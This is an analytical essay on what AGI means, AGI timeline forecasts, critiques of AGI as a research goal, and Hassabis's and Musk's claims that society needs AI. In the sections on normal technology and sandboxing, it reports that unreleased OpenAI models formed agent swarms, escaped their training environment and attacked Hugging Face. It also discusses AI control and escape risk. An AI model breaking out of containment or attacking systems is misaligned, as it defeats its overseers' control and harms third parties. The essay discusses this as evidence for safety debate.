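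The best systems do well on definitions that require a wide range of good work, but fall short of those that require every human ability or the ability to work alone for months. Brockman and his critics could therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether AGI is here. If Competent AGI is enough to protect humanity, the necessary system may already exist. The AGI that some people hope will discover new physics or run a vaccine programme by itself does not yet exist.

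### How definitions change the forecasts

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. In July 2026 the forecast was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a form of the Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Forecasters put this two years away even though AI was already solving research problems in mathematics, perhaps partly because somebody has to run these particular tests and publish the results.

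Under the Forecasting Research Institute's far stricter definition, an AGI must beat professionals in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The median expert on the institute's panel expected such a system in 2050.

That date assumes AGI will arrive before 2100, so it is earlier than it would be without that condition. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and thinks that, if it does arrive by then, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%.

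| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace people in an AI lab's coding | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | In two to three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, June 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

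Definitions explain only some of this spread. Hassabis has one of the most demanding definitions, yet he expects AGI about twenty years before the institute's median expert. He had previously said three to five years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). As a founder of DeepMind, he has probably seen more unreleased research than most forecasters, but he also has more reason to be optimistic about it.

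The earliest forecast in the table, "AGI 2027", is also the hardest to grade. It comes from the investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes the State of AI Report and grades his predictions every year. He counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. As Lee argues, he will have no clear way to grade "AGI 2027", because he has not defined AGI.

The 2050 figure may already be out of date. The institute finished its survey in May, when no model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Four months later, Astra had passed 60% using the same Standard harness. VentureBeat reported that on 25 November, five days after the Riemann announcement, Shane Legg brought forward a prediction he had held for nearly two decades.

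## Why do critics call AGI too vague or too early to be a goal?

Some critics think the argument over whether AGI has arrived comes from the more basic mistake of making AGI a goal. They give four main reasons: nobody agrees on what the term means, reaching AGI would change little at first, generality is the wrong aim, and the attempt is premature. A critic can hold one of these views and reject the rest. Some of them conflict, since anyone who calls generality the wrong aim must think the word means something.

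### A goal without an agreed meaning

Melanie Mitchell (2024) of the Santa Fe Institute described in *Science* how the goal has changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promised that within three to eight years there would be a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Researchers then found it much easier to build a chess champion than a robot that could fold laundry, and they narrowed the goal to "cognitive" tasks.

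Mitchell also thinks that many AI researchers misunderstand intelligence. They treat it as the power to reach a goal or maximise a reward, and as a single quantity that can be increased. On this view, it seems natural that an AGI would improve its own software until it was thousands of times more intelligent than people. Most cognitive scientists, she writes, see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suits a particular way of life and depends on a body, emotions and a culture. If they are right, there is no single quantity to increase, and a machine might be no better at redesigning itself than people are at re-engineering their brains.

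That last step is weak. Engineers can edit and copy software, which people cannot do with their brains, and AI systems already write a good deal of code. Mitchell's own history also shows that machines can do a task without the abilities people use for it. Computers beat people at chess without the general intelligence that scholars once thought they would need.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the fullest case against AGI as the single aim that gives a field its direction. They name six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

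- Illusion of consensus: people use one word for different goals, so they never argue about which goal they want.
- Supercharging bad science: vague aims produce claims that nobody can refute. Some researchers, for example, have credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual scene.
- Presuming value-neutrality: "intelligence", like "health", contains judgements about what is desirable, but definitions such as Legg and Hutter's look purely technical.
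- Goal lottery: luck and money can decide what researchers pursue, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark. Even Chollet's puzzles, on this view, have become one more score to chase.
- Generality debt: builders who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers who take short cuts leave work for later. The word also has at least eight meanings in AI research.
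- Normalized exclusion: the few companies that can afford enough computing power set the goals, while experts in other fields and the people affected have little say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the goal of AGI with specific goals, pursuing many goals and methods instead of one, and giving other disciplines and the public a larger role in choosing them. One way to start would be to spread computing power more evenly among different kinds of research.

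Critics are right that definitions of AGI contain hidden value judgements. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot rank two agents until somebody chooses a reference machine, and OpenAI's definition leaves out unpaid work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls the companies' definitions "political instruments" because each one directs attention to what the company is good at or wants to sell. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also finds value judgements in definitions that look technical.

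The evidence that AGI makes the six problems worse is much weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that AI research has these problems, but not that it would have fewer of them with another goal. One of their main examples of harm from exclusion, image recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, was narrow AI. A few companies would also still control the computing power if they devoted the same data centres to curing cancer.

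Defenders of the term reply that a careful definition can fix its vagueness. The researchers who argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence said the conclusion is straightforward "once you clear away certain confusions", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid the illusion of consensus, and they cannot rule out a definition that also avoids the other traps. But they object that people want AGI to be one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word attracts too much hype for any careful definition to contain.

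A lab can avoid the conflict with specific goals by setting precise milestones on the way to a broad aim. The point about hype has held up better. At the press briefing for Astra, Greg Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler notes, and then closed by announcing that its era had begun. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries that the focus on imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI is already having, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

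So vagueness is a decisive objection to anyone who announces or promises AGI without defining it, but a weak one to someone who specifies which tasks a system must do, how well, and with how much help.

### Would reaching AGI change anything?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accept that AGI may exist under some definitions. But in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in 2025 after OpenAI released its o3 model, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently.

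Some critics contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and because the bomb affected the war at once. Neither is true of AGI. Definitions based on its effects, such as OpenAI's, can be applied only after those effects have happened. Definitions based on what goes on inside a system are hard to check. Definitions based on tests encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests, whether or not the systems are useful.

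The effects would come slowly because a new technology has to pass through three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan expect diffusion to take decades because firms have to train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, average growth stayed below 3% a year.

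Even if AI makes research much faster, its effects can arrive slowly because other steps still take time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for research and eight for trials, approval and manufacturing. If AI made the research a hundred times as fast, the total would still be just over eight years. Saving more time would require speeding up the other steps, and society may not want to speed up all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an AI system cannot fully replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients.

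They make a similar argument about danger, distinguishing a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. In their view, people can keep even a very capable system under supervision. Companies have good business reasons to do so, and regulation can give them more.

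Events since then have supported their view that announcing AGI would have no implications for business. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era had no contractual effect, because OpenAI and Microsoft had already removed AGI from their agreement. The claim was not quite true in 2025, when an announcement could still have affected Microsoft's rights. Sam Altman has suggested that OpenAI may have reached AGI without realising it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

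Their distinction between capability and power has held up less well. Formosa Deportiva reported that in the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models formed swarms of hundreds of agents, broke out of their closed training environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. The models gained that power by using their capabilities, without anyone deciding to give it to them. The attack didn't depend on diffusion either, since no customer had adopted the models.

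Slow diffusion of AI delays benefits more reliably than harm. A vaccine has to pass through trials, factories and clinics before it protects many people, but a cyberattack may need only one AI system that escapes human control.

Even so, the attack does not make AGI a useful milestone. OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities because the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill, which the company defines by the catastrophe that skill could cause. OpenAI could apply that threshold without deciding whether Astra was AGI. Policymakers need warning lines, but they can act much more easily on a line for one dangerous ability than on a line for general intelligence.

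Kapoor and Narayanan admit they could be wrong about one possibility, that AI may start improving itself without limit. They want early warning systems for this, and point out that a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself, or could improve itself without being AGI.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan foresees AI advisers to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions, and argues that such advisers would be AGI or very close to it. "Normal" does seem an odd word for them, but Kapoor and Narayanan's case depends on how fast the economy would change, and their critic could agree with them about that.

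### Is generality the wrong aim?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI with a different target. Like Chollet, they think human intelligence is specialised, but they go further and deny that it is general at all. They argue that people overlook its limits because they can't see their own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess. They say he looks good only compared with other humans, and that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

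Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have so little of each that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true without affecting a definition that lists the tasks people can do and requires a machine to do them.

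Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a good definition of AGI: the goal must be achievable, consistent with the word "general", and measurable. They reject all the leading definitions. They think the goal in Legg and Hutter's definition is unachievable because no system with limited resources could do well in every computable environment. They call Hassabis's definition inconsistent with the word "general" because it covers only human cognitive tasks. They fault OpenAI's definition on measurability because it requires tests on an ever-growing list of jobs.

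The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the name. If "general" is the wrong word for the range of human abilities, researchers could call the goal something else and keep working towards it. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a misleading name matters when it describes the aim of a field, because it may lead researchers to copy people instead of aiming for abilities people lack.

Their argument for specialisation is stronger. They say that the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry. A system with a fixed amount of computing power has less for each task when it handles many, and training it on tasks that conflict can make it worse at each. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures because it was designed to do that.

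But learning one task can also help with others. Someone who learns to read can use the skill in law, medicine and cooking. Language models learn one narrow task, predicting the next word, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that they cannot do it well without learning a great deal about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to an open-ended range of other abilities.

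Results since then are mixed. General language models have contributed to major proofs in mathematics, but specialised robots are far more reliable at sorting car parts than language models are at loading dishwashers. A general system can also use specialised ones. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a model that plays chess badly can download a chess engine and play very well. Most definitions of AGI would allow that, so even if the best protein-folding system is narrow, an AGI could use it as a tool.

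The proposed replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to learn useful tasks that people cannot do, and the measure of success is how fast it learns. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but without his comparison to humans.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also more ambitious than most versions of AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would soon meet both the OpenAI Charter's definition and Hassabis's. The goal isn't much easier to measure either, because learning speed depends on which tasks the tester picks, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful. Their proposal is a good reason to test how quickly systems learn, but it does not show that aiming for generality is a mistake.

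Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to general systems on safety grounds. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, such as the maximum load for a bridge or the list of conditions a drug treats. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, Gebru and Torres say that nobody can do this for a system that its makers advertise as able to act in any environment.

A hospital can get around part of the problem by testing a general model on a sample of the work it will do there. That does not work well for an autonomous system that can leave its intended surroundings, as OpenAI's agents did during training. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, October 2026) sums up Altman's view by calling the "sandboxing" of superhuman models, or confining them for testing, an unsolved safety dilemma. The objection is therefore stronger now than when Gebru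 and Torres made it in 2024, though it applies to autonomy at least as much as to generality, since a narrow hacking program that escaped would also be dangerous.

Gebru and Torres also criticise the ideas behind the AGI project, which they trace to overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and through them to twentieth-century eugenics. A goal can be good even if some of its early supporters had bad reasons for it, and the history is more varied than this account suggests, since Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a warning about arms races. Their criticism is more useful as a caution that someone who expects AGI to bring a vast and wonderful future may excuse almost any harm on the way there. That expectation therefore needs very good evidence.

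### Is it too early?

In August 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo and Kerr, for *‘It’s missing something’*, that nobody has a theory of why AI models work so well or what they would need to become AGI. He compared the pursuit of AGI to running the Apollo programme without knowing how gravity works or how far away the moon is, and hoping that a bigger rocket would get there. Mitchell made a similar point in 2024, comparing predictions about AGI to astrobiology, which tries to say what life might be like on other planets without having seen any. She concluded that both need general principles.

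Engineers often succeed without a theory. They built useful steam engines long before physicists understood heat. AI models have also advanced further than Evans's rocket comparison would suggest, since they now solve research problems in mathematics that were out of reach in 2025.

Several arguments that AGI is premature relied on particular weaknesses of the systems of the time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is the most mathematical. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, and nothing corrects the mistakes, its chance of getting n steps right is:

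P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, a model would complete 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps only about 0.004%. Goldfeder and colleagues use this to argue that models that predict one word at a time will be unreliable over long tasks.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold. A model that checks its work can go back and fix a mistake. In mathematics, a computer can check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however long the proof is. But no computer can check whether a business plan is sensible, and reliability is still a problem in that kind of work.

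| Reason for thinking AGI premature | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models handle only situations close to their training data | Largely overtaken: Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people |
| Mistakes accumulate over long tasks | Overtaken where a computer can check each step; still a problem elsewhere |
| Models cannot keep learning after release | Partly overtaken: they can save notes, but nobody has shown that they improve at a job over months as people do |
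| Models need far more data than people | Still stands |
| Nobody has a theory of why models work | Still stands |
| Safety research lags behind capability | Still stands, with more evidence than before |

In 2025, Altman himself listed continual learning among the important things missing from GPT-5. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made the complaint about data, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet. Like Chollet, he judges intelligence by learning efficiency.

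The lack of a theory matters most for safety. Without one, developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it, and they may not think of the right test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. He added that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down when it was not confident enough that they were safe.

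Altman has also accepted part of this argument. He told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from then on. The Hugging Face attack had already led OpenAI to shut down parts of Astra's training.

Labs could argue that nobody can learn to control powerful systems without building some, and the attack did reveal a kind of failure that weaker models could not have shown. But this argument supports building in careful steps, with time to study each one, and labs can't take as much time as they like. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that the companies faced "intense" competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

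Building better models does least to address the objection that safety lags behind. This objection implies that a lab should not treat reaching AGI sooner as progress in itself, though it does not imply that AGI will always be a bad goal.

### The leaders who avoid the word

Altman has criticized the term since at least January 2025, when he said "AGI" had become "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. That August he said it was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). Days before Astra's launch, he said it was at best "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it an "irrelevant marketing term".

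He still uses the idea. At a preview of Astra he predicted that the model would invent things that matter, calling this "a very AGI-like thing". In July 2026 he said that the world was "in the singularity", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. That term is no clearer than "AGI". It usually refers to a point at which machines overtake human intelligence and improve too fast to predict or control.

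Fortune (2025) found Altman's retreat striking because OpenAI had used the promise of AGI to raise billions of dollars. He may have noticed that the word was no longer informative. But a company whose mission is AGI also benefits if outsiders cannot tell whether it has succeeded, and his remarks alone do not show which reason matters more to him.

Dario Amodei says "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" to be more precise about his predictions. His definition is more specific than most, and includes what the system could prove, write and build. Kapoor and Narayanan object that it conflates capability with power, because it also includes things people would have to let the system do, such as directing experiments and ordering materials. This ambiguity is serious for anyone worried about control, since a lab could build a system capable of these things without permitting it to do them.

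Mustafa Suleyman goes furthest, changing the goal as well as the name. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes AGI as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. Cloud Wars quotes him as rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI". In a companion essay, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes domain-specific superintelligence that stays permanently under human control. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

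The Verge, as quoted by SoylentNews, wrote in March 2026 that the new phrases tech leaders had coined essentially meant the same thing as AGI. This is roughly true of "powerful AI" but unfair to Suleyman's proposal. A system that is superhuman only at medicine would not be AGI under any of the leading definitions, and it might be easier to test and control.

### Can a vague goal still guide research?

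A defender of AGI can argue that a research field does not need a precise definition of its goal. Medicine has made enormous progress even though health, like AGI, is hard to define. Doctors disagree about whether ageing is a disease, and about how much pain or disability is compatible with being healthy.

The comparison does show that a vague goal can still be useful. People agree that a healed leg is better than a broken one, and researchers can work on clear cases like that without settling the difficult ones. AGI has clear cases too. Deep Blue was not AGI, and a system that could do every job as well as the best human would be. Researchers have also used the term to set a direction. Goertzel and Legg wanted machines with broad abilities when most of their colleagues were building narrow ones, and machines with broad abilities now exist.

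Medical researchers, however, turn health into specific goals they can test, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or helps patients live longer, and nobody has to declare that health has been achieved. A vague term can indicate a general direction, but it works badly as a trigger for an obligation. OpenAI has used AGI as such a trigger, first in its contract with Microsoft and still in its promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first.

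Health is also good for the person who has it, so making people healthier is a reason to want a treatment, even if its cost or side effects outweigh the benefit. Greater machine capability is valuable only for what people do with it. The ability to find flaws in hospital software could help engineers fix them, or help an attacker shut the hospital down. A researcher who asks whether work improves health is therefore already asking whether it helps anyone, while one who asks whether it brings AGI closer still has to ask that separately.

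Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that AI researchers may want some overall aim, and suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI, although they call for specific goals. Its advantage is that it describes an end, and AGI is at most a means to it. A lab that has already made AGI its goal has skipped comparing it with other means. A lab that wanted to prevent pandemics, for example, could compare a general system with a narrow one, or with better ventilation, and choose whichever protected more people relative to the risk it added.

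## What have lab leaders said about needing AGI to survive?

Some lab leaders think the alternatives to AI will fail. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have each said that something different will go badly wrong unless AI arrives in time, but neither said that humanity will die out without AGI.

### Hassabis and the cavalry

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a TIME interview, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis what the world would look like if people created AGI. Hassabis said that in ten years or more AI might cure all diseases and help develop fusion power, better batteries and superconductors. On climate change, he did not expect people to organise collective action quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, so he thought the only solution was "more technology, including AI assisted technologies". He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did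 not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He called AI "almost like the cavalry" and added, "I think we need the cavalry today."

The rest of Hassabis's answer is much weaker than the word "need" suggests. Being very worried about society is different from thinking that everyone will almost certainly die. He expected AI to "help with" pressing problems, and the two he named, climate and disease, could do terrible harm without ending the species. He also guessed in the same interview that AGI was five to ten years away, which would have been too late for a society that literally needed rescuing in April 2025.

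It also isn't clear that solving these problems would take AGI. Perrigo asked about AGI, but Hassabis credited technology in general when he spoke about climate. A narrow AI system that found a better battery material would fit that description, and AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, is narrow. To show that society needs AGI, he would have to argue that narrow AI could not make the necessary discoveries or would make them too late, and he did not argue this in the interview.

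Another of Hassabis's arguments has more to do with survival. He thinks scarcity is a major source of conflict, because when resources are limited one side's gain is another's loss. If AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, he said, energy would cost almost nothing. Countries could then turn as much seawater into drinking water as they liked, make rocket fuel from it, and eventually mine asteroids. He calls this "radical abundance".

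Perrigo objected that land would still be finite and that people could still amass wealth by mining asteroids. Hassabis accepted that some people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with this. His argument therefore gives a reason to think AGI could prevent some wars. That would, on balance, help humanity survive if AGI did not also cause new wars, but the argument does not imply that humanity is doomed without AGI.

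### The condition he attaches

Hassabis said AI would help "if we build AI correctly". He worries that people will use it to do harm, for example by looking for toxins instead of cures, and that developers will lose control of systems that can improve themselves. He called keeping control an extremely difficult challenge. When Perrigo asked how likely AI systems were to seek power and escape, Hassabis said experts disagreed and "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk".

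Hassabis's claim is only about AGI that people build correctly. Such AGI might improve humanity's chances of survival even if attempting to build AGI would worsen them, just as a drug can help every patient who takes the right dose and still do more harm than good if most patients take the wrong one. Someone who cannot quantify the risk of failure has no firm basis for saying whether the attempt would improve those chances.

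Hassabis's pessimism about cooperation also weakens his argument. In February 2025, two months before the TIME interview appeared, he said that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, which he thought would be very difficult, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). "Just look at climate," he said. He used the failure to cooperate on climate change first as evidence that countries would struggle to make AI safe, and then as a reason for wanting AI. These points may both be true, but the worse countries are at cooperating, the less likely they are to build AI safely.

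Hassabis could reply that AI is easier to coordinate than climate policy, since nearly everyone uses fossil fuels but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. That reply is reasonable for now, but it may not remain so, because he also told Perrigo that models anyone can download were already "pretty good" and that people all over the world could use them for anything.

### What he said in 2026

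Hassabis sounded more cheerful in February 2026, when he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" (Lichtenberg, 2026). At Stanford in June, he recalled the business plan he had pitched to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). The plan is extremely ambitious about what AI could do, but it leaves open whether people could solve the same problems without AI.

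Hassabis's essay on AGI, which Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe* (2026) dates to 14 July, is the best evidence of how he now makes the case. He writes that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and that it will help solve some of society's biggest problems. His examples are drug discovery, clean energy and new materials. He doesn't mention the cavalry, or climate change by name, or any worry about a society without AI.

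He worries instead about the race to build it. He is confident people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he says is not happening. He proposes an American standards body that would examine the most capable models before release. Labs would take part voluntarily at first, sharing each model up to 30 days in advance. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

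Someone who believed humanity would need AGI within a century could easily support the proposed slowdown, though they would find it hard to do so if they thought the danger was close. Hassabis's essay softens his public case for AGI but doesn't retract what he told TIME. He may still hold that view and have left it out because he was arguing for safety tests.

### Musk and the American debt

Musk has used much stronger language. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, he said he expected AI and robots to make the economy grow by more than 10% a year before long. Patel asked why, then, he had cut government spending when he led the Department of Government Efficiency. Musk answered that he had wanted to buy time. Without AI and robots, he said, the United States was "1000% going to go bankrupt" and would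 "fail as a country", because nothing else could solve the national debt. He had made a similar claim on another podcast the previous November, according to Fortune (2025).

Musk's claim has the form of strict necessity, but it is about a government's finances. Argentina has defaulted on its debts several times, and its people and state have survived. A United States bankruptcy would cause enormous hardship and might make wars more likely, but Musk did not argue that it would lead to human extinction.

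The claim is also economically doubtful. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* that the debt was $38.5 trillion and cost about $1 trillion a year in interest. But the United States borrows in its own currency and its central bank can buy government bonds, and both make an outright default less likely. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, did warn that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" unless the country changes course. Congress could do so by raising taxes or cutting spending.

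A simple formula shows how growth helps. Let b be the debt as a share of the country's annual income, i the interest rate, g the growth of income in money terms, and d the amount the government borrows before paying interest, also as a share of income. A year later the debt will be roughly:

b × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the debt is 120% of income and the interest rate is 3%.

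| Case | Borrowing before interest | Debt a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows 2%, prices steady | 3% of income | 124% |
| Output grows 10%, prices steady | 3% of income | 115% |
| Output grows 10%, prices fall 8% | 3% of income | 125% |
| Output grows 2%, prices steady | Surplus of 2% of income | 119% |

Fast growth reduces the debt in the second case, as Musk expects, but a budget surplus with ordinary growth also reduces it in the fourth. The third case is a problem for his argument, because he has predicted that AI and robots will probably cause significant deflation. Ma points out that falling prices make a debt harder to bear. If prices fell far enough, the growth Musk relies on could leave the government worse off, unless interest rates fell too.

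Musk would presumably reply that politicians will never produce a surplus. He told Patel that he had found even obvious waste extremely difficult to cut. His argument has the same structure as Hassabis's about climate: people know of other solutions but won't adopt them, so technology will have to solve the problem.

### Musk and China

In the same interview, Musk also said that without breakthrough innovations in the United States, China "will utterly dominate". He said China has four times as many people as the United States and refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. He expected its electricity output to pass three times America's during 2026. The American birth rate has been too low to replace the population since about 1971, so he thinks the United States has no chance of winning "on the human front", though it might win with robots.

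Patel objected that if skill in manufacturing decides who can build the most robots, China may get them first. Musk conceded that it might, but thought a small number of robots could soon help build more, and that the country making hundreds of millions of them a year would be by far the most competitive.

This argument is about which country will be more powerful, whether or not he is right about the robots. People in China are part of humanity, and humanity could survive Chinese dominance unless it led to a catastrophic war or a comparable disaster.

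### Births and Mars

Musk sometimes talks about the end of civilisation or of humanity, but he usually proposes a remedy other than AGI. In December 2021 he told an audience that "if people don't have more children, civilization is going to crumble" (Hou, 2021). The next year he called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming (Fortune, 2022). He has also told Fox News that humanity will cease to exist unless birth rates change markedly (NewsNation, *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*).

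These are his most direct claims about survival, and the remedy is more children. Robots could do the work of missing workers, as he told Patel, but they would not increase the population. If a falling birth rate did threaten the species, AGI would help only if it led people to have more children, perhaps by making them richer or giving them more free time.

He also regards Mars as an insurance policy for humanity, according to Fortune (2026), and wants a self-sustaining city there, as Fortune (2024) reported. A city that could survive without supplies from Earth would protect humanity against a disaster confined to Earth, such as a huge asteroid impact. AI might make the city easier to build, but that does not make AGI necessary.

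Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not follow people to Mars. Musk said he wasn't sure AI was his main worry, and that the important thing was consciousness. He expects AI to make up the vast majority of intelligence, and thinks it would be good for intelligence to continue, "ideally" including human intelligence. He described himself as "very pro-human" and wants people to be "along for the ride". But the consciousness and intelligence he most wants to preserve could outlast humanity, so an argument that AI will carry intelligence into the future is not evidence that it will save people.

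Musk came closest to connecting these ideas when he explained his involvement in politics. He said America has to last long enough to extend life to other planets and to develop AI and robots to the point where "we can ensure that the future is good". This doesn't make AI necessary for survival, even if AI could fix America's finances, America could then settle Mars, and a settlement there could protect humanity. Every step has alternatives. For example, Congress could reduce the debt without AI, and another country could settle Mars.

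### Amodei and the companies' missions

In an interview that the World Economic Forum included in its podcast, Dario Amodei was asked whether humanity would get through the "technological adolescence" of AI without destroying itself. He answered, "I think this is a risk." He said people could address it if they worked together, but that something might go wrong if everyone raced ahead without guardrails. He was discussing AI as a danger to human survival. Amodei also expects great benefits from powerful AI, but that is not a claim that people would die out without it.

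The missions of OpenAI (AGI that benefits everyone) and Anthropic (a safe transition to transformative AI) also do not include a claim that humanity needs AGI to survive. Sam Altman or Amodei could support these missions while believing that humanity would have survived without AGI. Both missions fit the view that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should help build it. This view gives a reason to join the race even if the world would be safer without one.

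### How strong is each claim?

The table sorts the statements by what each speaker actually said. "Prosperity only" covers health and wealth as well as government finances.

| Statement | What is at stake | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| None of those above | Survival of humanity, almost certainly lost without AGI | Strict necessity |
| Hassabis, April 2025: society needs "the cavalry" | Society's ability to handle climate change, disease and scarcity | Net benefit to survival, on a generous reading |
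| Hassabis, July 2026: AGI will help solve society's biggest problems | Medicine, energy, materials, abundance | Prosperity only |
| Musk, February 2026: the US will go bankrupt without AI and robots | One country's finances | Prosperity only |
| Musk, February 2026: China "will utterly dominate" without American breakthroughs | One country's power | Defence against rivals |
| Musk, February 2026: AI and robots can help "ensure that the future is good" | The future of civilisation | Net benefit to survival, but vague |
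| OpenAI's Charter, 2018: AGI should benefit all of humanity | Who gains from AGI | Prosperity only |

The table omits Musk's remarks about births and Mars because they don't propose AI as the remedy, and Amodei's answer because it describes a danger from AI.

This reading of Hassabis's first statement is generous, because he never mentioned extinction. A listener could reasonably take "very worried about society" to include a fear of collapse, not only of slower progress in medicine. But quoting the cavalry remark as a prediction that humanity will die out without AGI would misrepresent him.

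### What the speakers stand to gain, and what they fear

All three men have a commercial interest in people believing that AI is essential. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for about $650 million in 2014. He stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*) but is now its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also founded and runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. In his memo about the change, he told staff it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*.

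Musk's companies sell nearly everything he says America needs. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, which he calls "the infinite money glitch" because robots could make more robots. KQED reported in February 2026 that he had merged his AI company, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX, and was planning to take the combined company public. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to Claude.

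A claim can be true even if the person making it has a commercial interest in it. Hassabis says he has worked on AI all his life because he thinks it will be enormously beneficial, so his belief may well be why he is in the business. A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take the claim on trust. Anyone can check Musk's argument about debt against published figures, and whether it holds up doesn't depend on what he sells. Hassabis's cavalry remark is harder to check because he gave no estimate of how society would fare without AI, and much of its force comes from his authority.

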